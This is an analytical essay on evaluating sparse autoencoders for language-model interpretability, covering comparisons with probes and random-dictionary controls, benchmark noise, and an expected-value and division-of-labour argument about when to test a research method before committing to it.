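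A commenter on DeepMind's post gave a reason why a probe could outperform even a latent that exactly matches the model's concept of harmful intent. The model's concept may differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. If the two agree on 97% of requests, the latent is right 97% of the time, while a probe trained on the labels can learn the human concept and reach 99% or more. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. A team could have tried this with Llama 2's chat version in 2023, though a linear probe trained on refusals might have done better on that test too.

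Nanda replied that his view rested on a pattern of results, not on probing alone. The pattern included failures on practical tasks, few convincing successes, and faults in the latents themselves, such as absorption, missing concepts and latents that often fail to activate when they should. He would have been content with latents that did slightly worse than probes, but the large gap suggested to him that the latents hadn't captured the right concepts.

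Nanda's argument is strong because it combines many results, which a team with one early study couldn't have done. Suppose a good method fails each test a third of the time. If the failures are independent, it will fail all five of five tests only about 0.4% of the time. But five probing tests would share the weakness Marks described, so their failures wouldn't be independent. Unlearning and steering add more evidence than further probing datasets would, although they too start from a concept someone has already chosen.

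Marks thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. This is close to Nanda's reason for testing early, so Marks wasn't arguing for delay, and the two mainly disagree about which tasks to use. Marks thinks a fair test can let people exclude latents after reading them, as his team did with the biographies. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He expects most of the value to come from overseeing a model's thinking when no data can isolate the part that matters.

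A model might tell people what it believes is true, or what it thinks they believe. If these two answers would be the same on every example that people can label, a probe can't learn to distinguish them, but someone who can read the latents might be able to. Nobody knew in 2023 how to build a realistic test of this, and the biographies were a simple substitute that turned out to be too easy. Marks accepts that deleting gendered words works well on the biographies, which makes him less confident that his method would work on harder cases. He still thinks it could solve a problem that almost no other technique can.

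### DeepMind's doubts about its own test

Smith and colleagues were also unsure what their result showed. After the experiment, they were "a lot more confused" about whether even the best possible autoencoder should beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data.

They divide what a probe can learn into three parts. Noise is a pattern found only in the training examples. A spurious correlation also holds for new examples of the same type, but not for different ones. The true signal holds everywhere. With enough data, both kinds of probe ignored the noise, so the gap on out-of-distribution data had to come from how well each avoided spurious correlations. Latents did worse, and the team's possible explanations have very different consequences:

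| Possible explanation | What it would mean for the method |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple combination of the model's concepts | Even a perfect autoencoder would fail, which may be a fundamental problem |
| The autoencoder learned the right concepts badly or missed some | Better training might fix it |
| Latents represent misleading cues as clearly as real ones | People might fix it by removing the misleading latents |

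The team wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fixable faults from fundamental ones. A low score in early 2024 would have been at least as hard to interpret, because researchers knew less then about how to train autoencoders.

The team found successes hard to interpret too. A method can succeed on one task because the researchers picked a favourable case, or for a reason they didn't expect. Even several real successes may not justify developing it. The team therefore thinks nobody should change their mind much over a single result, but it still considers practical tasks one of the better sources of evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues are similarly careful, saying they can't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

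### Readable latents from random networks

Sparse autoencoders can also get encouraging scores when there is little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined this in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several random versions of each model. In one, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of the original weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start of the model. They also used the models as they were before training.

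They trained autoencoders on all the versions and scored 100 latents from each. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then saw texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the latent was active on the marked tokens. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared. Scores for the trained and random models were much closer to each other than to the control's. Variance explained and other standard measures followed broadly the same pattern.

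One possible reason is that text already has the structure autoencoders look for. Suppose the activations entering a layer are a sum of a few directions from a large set, so x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

A random linear layer changes the directions in the data but leaves the sparse code z exactly as sparse as before, so an autoencoder can recover z even though the layer has learned nothing. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network that included them. Even data without sparse structure became easier to describe with a few latents, so random networks may create some of this structure.

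Another measure did separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, the researchers calculated the share pₜ of its total activity that fell on each token t, and then the entropy:

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

A latent that is active only on the word "file" has an entropy of 0. One whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. Many of the random models' latents responded to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain.

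Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2023 when they inspected latents from their shuffled model. The later study supports their conclusion that training adds something, but it also shows that an average interpretability score can fail to reflect it. Heap and colleagues first wrote that the results suggested autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In a later version they blamed the measures instead, and said that autoencoders trained on real models may still learn meaningful features.

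### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the directions of all latents at random values and trained only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In a third, less strict version, the latents' directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

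The study's summary compares the best frozen dictionary on each measure with a fully trained one. The frozen dictionaries nearly matched the trained one for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for detecting a concept with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72). On a test of editing facts, they scored 0.73, slightly above the trained dictionary's 0.72. In that test, researchers try to make a model place Paris in Japan by copying some latent values from "Tokyo", without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

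These figures come from different frozen dictionaries, none of which did as well as the trained one on every measure. The table gives the results for one design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
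| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The softer version is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction r, and f is the direction of some concept, at right angles to r. Training can move the latent to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.6 could therefore be very useful, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent has almost no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of any particular concept. When the encoder was fixed at random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

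Training also gave some advantage in repeated runs. With three random starting points per dictionary, the trained ones explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of the 30 and at editing facts in 20. In a later layer of the same model, the trained dictionary scored 0.81 at detecting a concept with one latent, compared with 0.76 for the best frozen one. Training helps, but by less than one would expect if high scores meant that an autoencoder had found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

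These studies give strong reason not to have judged autoencoders in 2023 by how readable their latents were. They matter less for the protocol, which requires latents to beat linear probes, LEACE and other baselines. If a random dictionary roughly matches a trained one but both do worse than a probe, both fail. The protocol also includes random controls, so the team would have noticed if training had made little difference.

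Weak baselines are a more likely cause of false success under the protocol. Latents seemed to do well on biology, biased biographies and the search for a hidden goal until researchers compared them with attention-based probes, word deletion and semantic search. Marks concludes from such cases that the original success was weaker evidence for autoencoders than it seemed, and that people need interpretability less often than he had thought. A 2023 team could have used all three baselines but might not have thought of them.

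### Noise in the standard measures

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench. He ran each of them five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random choices made during the evaluation. Any difference between runs was therefore noise. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two single scores must differ by about

t × s × √2 ≈ 3.93 s

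before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. Here t is 2.78, which allows for having only five runs. When probes used a single latent and five datasets, s was 0.009, so a difference smaller than about 0.035 could easily be noise. The gap of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' frozen and trained dictionaries would be too small to trust from one run of each.

Two measures were unfit for use. One, spurious correlation removal, automates Marks and colleagues' experiment on biographies. It switches off the latents most associated with a misleading attribute and measures how much a biased probe improves. The other, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether this damages that probe more than others. Under some settings, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, as if training made it worse.

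Chanin also tested these measures on artificial data with known directions. He built a perfect autoencoder from the true directions and compared it with 35 trained ones. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of the trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. With 500 latents switched off instead of the usual 10, better autoencoders tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.64). Scores on targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with recovery of the true directions at the usual setting. If a team had automated the biography task this way in 2023, it could have rejected a perfect autoencoder. The audit doesn't cover the original version of the task, in which people read the latents and decide which to remove.

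The other measures worked better but were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four similar versions of one design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, the best-scoring version was different for each of the three starting points. Probing on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected was the most reliable method in the audit. With a single latent, a difference of only 0.004 between two scores was enough to distinguish versions reliably, about a ninth of the difference needed with five datasets. Chanin attributes this to the larger number of datasets and more careful fitting of the probes.

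This noise would have mattered most to a team running a single study in 2023 to find the best autoencoder. The team could easily have picked the wrong design and spent months improving it. Comparing latents with a linear probe is easier when the gap is large, but the protocol's margin for classification is only 2 percentage points. A team with five datasets and one latent per probe couldn't have measured such a small difference reliably. The longer study in the previous schedules should reduce the problem considerably, because it uses about 40 datasets, up to 16 latents per probe and at least three dictionaries per layer. Under the protocol, unclear results also count as inconclusive, so noise would more often delay the verdict than reverse it.

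### Estimated error rates

The estimates below are judgements, because nobody ran the protocol and its error rates can't be measured. They apply to the several-month study that would have finished in April 2024. They assume that the team uses the one retry the protocol allows after an inconclusive result, and counts a second inconclusive result as a failure.

| Cause of a false failure | Estimated chance |
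|---|---|
| The dictionaries are too crude, even after a second attempt | 10–15% |
| The tasks miss what the method is good at | 15–25% |
| Noise hides a real advantage | 2–5% |

If these causes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), where a, b and c are the chances in the table. This gives a false-failure rate of about 25–40%. The second cause has the highest estimated chance because the study leaves out the discovery task, where autoencoders later looked best. The full test includes that task but would lower the rate only to about 20–35%. With 30 attempts per group, a method with a true advantage of exactly 25 points would fall short of that margin about half the time.

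A reasonable estimate of the false-success rate is 10–20%. Requiring success on two models makes a lucky pass unlikely, so most of the risk comes from baselines that the team didn't think of. Less careful studies would have a much higher rate. Three of the five practical studies from 2024 that Kantamneni and colleagues listed favoured autoencoders, although the larger comparisons that followed were mostly negative.

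At the middle of each range, a method worth the investment would pass about 67% of the time, and one that wasn't would pass about 15%. A pass would therefore be about four and a half times as likely for a good method as for a bad one. A failure would be weaker evidence, since it would be about two and a half times as likely for a bad method as for a good one. Repeating the study with other teams would reduce errors from noise and missing baselines, but it would do little about badly chosen tasks if every team chose similar ones.

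## A worked calculation of the bet

A test that rejects a good method about a third of the time can still be worth running if it might prevent enough wasted effort. We can weigh that risk against the effort saved by calculating the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. All values here are in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is what a typical researcher would otherwise achieve in a year.

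### Committing at once or testing first

Suppose that sparse autoencoders have a chance p of being transformative, in which case they are worth B, and that otherwise they are worth nothing. A large commitment costs K either way. A transformative method passes the test with chance s, and a poor one passes with chance f. The test costs c, and waiting for it reduces the benefit of a transformative method by d. The two policies are then worth:

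Commit at once: pB − K

Test first and commit only on a pass: ps(B − d) − K[ps + (1 − p)f] − c

The square brackets contain the overall chance of a pass, since the team pays K only if the method passes.

This example uses p = 0.1, s = 0.7, f = 0.2, K = 100, d = 100 and c = 2. The chance that the method is transformative and passes the test is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the chance that it is poor and passes is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the total chance of a pass is 0.25. If B is 1,500, committing at once is worth 0.1 × 1,500 − 100 = 50, and testing first is worth 0.07 × (1,500 − 100) − 0.25 × 100 − 2 = 71. If B is 3,000, committing at once is worth 200 and testing first is worth 176.

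These inputs are illustrative. Nobody can measure p or B even now, and people in 2023 described their hopes in words.

K is easier to estimate. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that 10 to 50 full-time researchers were working on sparse autoencoders, and Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, from the following year's edition, estimated 50 to 100. Adding the ranges gives 60 to 150 researcher-years over two years. Both estimates are rough because the reviewers weren't specialists and spent about an hour on each entry in 2024. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reports about two hours per entry the next year. The later estimate also covers related methods and some of the critical tests, and neither includes computing.

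The other inputs need less guesswork. The several-month study described earlier would take a little under one researcher-year and the full test about 3.6, so c = 2 lies between them. If 50 researchers started five months late, they would lose about 21 researcher-years of work. The estimate d = 100 is deliberately higher because tools may matter most just before powerful AI arrives. For B, a method that doubled the output of 100 researchers for fifteen years would be worth 1,500 researcher-years.

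### Where the two policies break even

Subtracting the value of committing from the value of testing shows what the test gains and loses:

K(1 − q) − psd − c − p(1 − s)B, where q = ps + (1 − p)f

The first term is the commitment the team avoids when the method fails, which is worth 75. Delay subtracts 7 on average, and the test itself subtracts 2. The last term subtracts the value of good methods that the test wrongly rejects, which is 45 when B is 1,500 and 90 when B is 3,000. The net benefit of testing is therefore 21 in the first case and −24 in the second.

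Setting the difference to zero gives the break-even value of B:

B = [K(1 − q) − psd − c] / [p(1 − s)] = (75 − 7 − 2) / 0.03 = 2,200

Testing first is better below 2,200, and committing at once is better above it. Neither is worthwhile if B is below about 490.

The test result should also change the team's estimate of the chance that the method is transformative. A pass raises it from 0.1 to 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28, and a failure lowers it to 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04. Committing to the method after a pass is therefore a better bet than before, but the method will still probably not be transformative.

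A test is worth running only if some result would change what the team does. The value of information is the expected gain from making a better decision. A perfect test that took no work or time would let the team commit only if the method is transformative, which is worth 0.1 × (1,500 − 100) = 140 researcher-years. That is 90 more than committing at once, so no test could be worth more than 90 researcher-years to this team.

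When B is 3,000, a failed test shouldn't change the decision. The remaining chance of 0.04 makes a late commitment worth 0.04 × 2,900 − 100 = 16, which is better than giving up. The expected value is 200 for skipping the test, 188 for testing and then committing whatever the result, and 176 for testing and giving up if it fails. Someone who sincerely believed in a benefit this large could therefore accept the poor results of 2025 as evidence and still reasonably carry on.

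This makes B the main point of disagreement, and enthusiasts can easily overestimate it. With a large enough B, the same formula justifies committing to almost any long shot. But if other long shots also have a large B, the loss from taking researchers away from them is greater than K = 100, which values their time at the rate for ordinary projects. Suppose those 100 researcher-years had an expected value of 200 on another long shot. Committing to sparse autoencoders with B = 3,000 would then gain 300 and lose 200, and testing first would again be better, because the break-even value of B would rise to (150 − 7 − 2) / 0.03 = 4,700.

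### How much the inputs matter

The table gives the break-even value of B for other values of p and s, with the remaining inputs unchanged.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 | 2,960 | 4,800 | 14,000 |
| p = 0.1 | 1,400 | 2,200 | 6,200 |
| p = 0.2 | 620 | 900 | 2,300 |

A more optimistic team has less reason to test, and at p = 0.2 and s = 0.7, committing at once is better for any B above 900. A test that recognises good methods more reliably makes waiting much more attractive, because the team rejects fewer of them. With the midpoints of the earlier error-rate estimates, s = 0.67 and f = 0.15, the break-even B is about 2,150, almost the same as in the main case.

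The middle column also gives a rule that doesn't require separate guesses for p and B. The expected benefit pB at break-even is 240, 220 and 180, or roughly twice K. So with a test of this quality, a team should commit without testing only if it expects to get back at least about twice what it puts in.

Delay has a limited effect on the comparison, because the team suffers the loss only if the method is good and passes. With B at 1,500, testing first stays ahead until d reaches 400. A fixed d may favor testing too much, since the loss from delay could grow with the benefit. But if waiting destroyed a tenth of the benefit, whatever its size, the break-even value of B would fall only to about 1,970.

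The result depends much more on whether work on a disappointing method has some value. The formulas treat such work as a total loss, although sparse autoencoders turned out to be useful for discovery, and researchers still use the public dictionaries. If half the effort is as useful as whatever else people would have done, the formulas should subtract only 50 for committing. Committing at once is then worth 100 when B is 1,500, compared with 83.5 for testing first, and the break-even value of B falls to 950. This is probably the best defence of the large investment, but it assumes that the by-products were worth about half of what the same people would have achieved elsewhere, which nobody has measured.

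### Exploring while testing

A third policy is to start exploring with a small team at once, run the test in parallel, and delay only the large commitment until the test is done. This is possible because most of the work on a test can be done during exploration. If the method fails the test, the small team continues exploring and tests it once more.

This policy needs a few more inputs. Let e be the cost of exploration, and let d₁ and d₂ be the losses from delay if the method passes on the first or second attempt. Let s₂ and f₂ be the chances that a transformative method and a poor one pass the second test after failing the first. The policy is worth

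ps(B − d₁) + p(1 − s)s₂(B − d₂) − KQ − c(1 + r) − e

where Q is the overall chance of committing and r = 0.75 is the chance of needing a second test.

Suppose exploration takes 4 units of effort, perhaps four people for a year, and halves the first delay loss to 50 because later work goes faster. A pass on the second attempt comes later, so d₂ is 150. A method that has failed once is more likely to fail again, so s₂ is 0.5 and f₂ is 0.1, both lower than on the first test. Then Q = 0.25 + 0.015 + 0.072 = 0.337, and the three policies compare as follows.

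| Policy | B = 1,500 | B = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit at once | 50 | 200 |
| Test first, no second test | 71 | 176 |
| Explore, test alongside, retest | 81 | 208 |

The staged policy beats the other two for any B between about 860 and 3,540. Above that range, the team should commit at once. Below it, a second test isn't worthwhile because the benefit is too small to justify the extra chance of committing to a poor method.

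Most of the advantage comes from the second test, which recovers half of the good methods that failed the first. Without the second test, the staged policy would be worth 70.5 when B is 1,500, about the same as testing first, because the gain from the shorter delay roughly offsets the loss from exploring.

A retest helps only if something has changed since the first test. If a good method that failed once had only a 20% chance of passing the second time, the retest would lose slightly more than it gained. Repeating the same test on the same kind of dictionary is even worse, because almost any method would eventually pass by luck. A poor method with an independent 20% chance of passing each time would pass at least one of three tests 49% of the time, and at least one of five 67% of the time.

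So a team needs a specific reason to expect a different result. agarriga, who considers the retreat from sparse autoencoders an overcorrection, suggests several changes that could provide one. An autoencoder could use earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active, or reinforcement learning could choose them. Researchers could also model concepts as points lying between a few extreme examples instead of as directions. Each change would give the small team something to build and a reason to test again, but none would justify a large commitment before that second test.

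In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda says that projects trying to solve a task should use whatever works, but projects developing a method can reasonably continue after losing to a baseline. This distinction supports keeping a small team at work after a failure. The two-week explorations in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* follow the same staged pattern on a much smaller scale.

### Why good individual choices can crowd one method

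The calculation so far treats the field as one team making a single decision. But many teams each chose their own work, and choices that were sensible for each team could still leave too many people on the same method.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist rationally chooses it. They still haven't found the structure, because only model-building would have succeeded.

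He describes each method by a return function, which gives its chance of success when n people work on it. One version is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to more people. The first few researchers add a lot and later ones add less. The community does best when moving one more person in either direction wouldn't help, which happens when the number on the better method is

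n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

with N researchers in all. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed.

Suppose there are 100 researchers, k is 0.05, and the two methods have a 0.3 and 0.1 chance of success with unlimited effort. The best division is 61 people on the better method and 39 on the worse one, which gives a 37% chance of success. Putting all 100 on the better method gives only 30%, even though that method is three times as promising.

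The distinction between pursuing an idea and believing it doesn't remove this problem. Kitcher points out that someone who only wants to find the truth has reason to pursue the better-supported idea as well as believe it. Working on the less promising one makes sense for someone who considers what everyone else is doing.

Ambition can lead some people to choose the less popular method. If everyone wants a prize for solving the problem, and each person on the successful method is equally likely to win it, a method becomes less attractive as more people join it. In the example, people would keep switching until 85 were on the better method and 15 on the other. The community's chance of success would then be 35%, which recovers about two-thirds of what it lost by putting everyone on one method.

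But 85 is still well above the ideal 61, because each person considers their own chance of winning, not how much they would add to the community's chance. Moving one person to the neglected method would lower the crowded method's chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points and raise the neglected method's by 0.23. That person has no reason to move, though, because they are equally likely to win the prize with either method.

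Interpretability researchers probably had less reason to spread out across methods than Kitcher's chemists did. Public dictionaries and tools for browsing latents made sparse autoencoders easier to work on as more people joined. Nanda calls interpretability "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that some people can't resist, and thinks a bias towards a field leads people to allocate effort badly. agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he mentored.

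Under Kitcher's return function, the size of the commitment can also matter more than its timing. The earlier formulas treat K as all or nothing. If k were 0.05 for each researcher-year spent on sparse autoencoders, the first 40 researcher-years would achieve about 86% of what unlimited effort could. With p at 0.1 and B at 1,500, their net value would be 130 − 40 = 90, more than that of any of the three policies above. Another 60 researcher-years would add only 19 before subtracting the extra effort. This value of k is invented, and the result would differ for a method that needs a critical mass of work. With these numbers, though, a field should start a moderate amount of work without waiting for a test and stop well short of 100 researcher-years.

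### Communities that agree too soon

Even researchers who care only about the truth can converge on one method too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman describes four doctors comparing an old treatment with a new one. The old treatment is well understood, so only trials of the new one produce information. The doctors initially estimate the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and the two with estimates above 0.5 try it.

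Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly against it. A better treatment would produce each result 40% of the time, and a worse one 60%. Anyone who hears about both results multiplies their odds by (0.4 / 0.6)², or 4/9. The most optimistic doctor falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and everyone else is lower. All four go back to the old treatment, so no further trial can correct the mistake. This happens 16% of the time when the new treatment is better. If the most optimistic doctor had seen only her own result, she would still be at about 0.56 and would have tried again.

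Zollman then simulated groups in which each member sees either everyone's results or only their neighbours', running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups that shared less were more likely to settle on the better treatment but took much longer.

This describes the risk in 2025 better than the enthusiasm in 2024. A few widely read negative results could persuade so many people to stop working on sparse autoencoders that nobody would notice if a later version worked. The staged policy guards against this by keeping a small team working on them.

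In 2024 the danger was instead that too many people would work on the uncertain method. In Zollman's model, such a community always corrects itself, because every attempt shows how well the method works. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders didn't show this. A lower reconstruction error was very little evidence of practical value, so researchers could work on the method for months without getting the evidence that would have led some of them to work on something else. The results people shared were often vivid successes. For example, Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up, which kept bringing the bridge into its answers. Nanda says in the 80,000 Hours interview that very few people asked him whether a written instruction could have done the same.

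For sparse autoencoders, larger tests with good baselines would have addressed the problem more directly than having researchers talk to each other less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. When Rosenstock and colleagues made the difference larger, enlarged the groups or gave each researcher more data, sharing less no longer helped and only slowed everyone down. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that ways of keeping a community diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a method that works.

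### Whether anyone could have chosen differently

An obvious objection is that no one decided to spend 100 researcher-years on sparse autoencoders, so it seems unfair to judge the total as if someone had. Kitcher asks what a "philosopher-monarch" would do with a country's scientists, but nobody had that kind of control over interpretability research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the funders of sparse autoencoder work as "everyone, roughly".

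The objection is right about the total, but some people controlled large parts of it. Kitcher notes that a community can get stuck on one method when a person who switches to another can't achieve enough alone to make it attractive. The head of a laboratory can solve this by moving several people together, as the leaders of Google DeepMind's team did in 2025. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* argues more generally that institutions, and not only an invisible hand, influence the division of labour, and that training and recruitment matter a great deal because it is difficult to move scientists from one method to another. In interpretability, mentors had this influence over many newcomers who had not yet specialised.

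Leaders could also change what other teams did. Nanda says he wrote up DeepMind's negative results "slightly provocatively" to help move the field away from sparse autoencoders, and he thinks the field has since corrected a fair amount.

The calculation helps show who had enough reason to run a test alone. With B at 1,500, testing first gains the field 23 researcher-years, before subtracting the 2 that the test takes. If each team's share of that gain matches its share of the commitment, a small team responsible for 5% would gain about 1.2 researcher-years. That is less than the test takes, so the team could sensibly leave it to someone else. If every team were that small, nobody would run a test that the whole field needed. A lab responsible for 20% would gain 4.6 researcher-years, more than twice what the test takes, and wouldn't need anyone else to cooperate.
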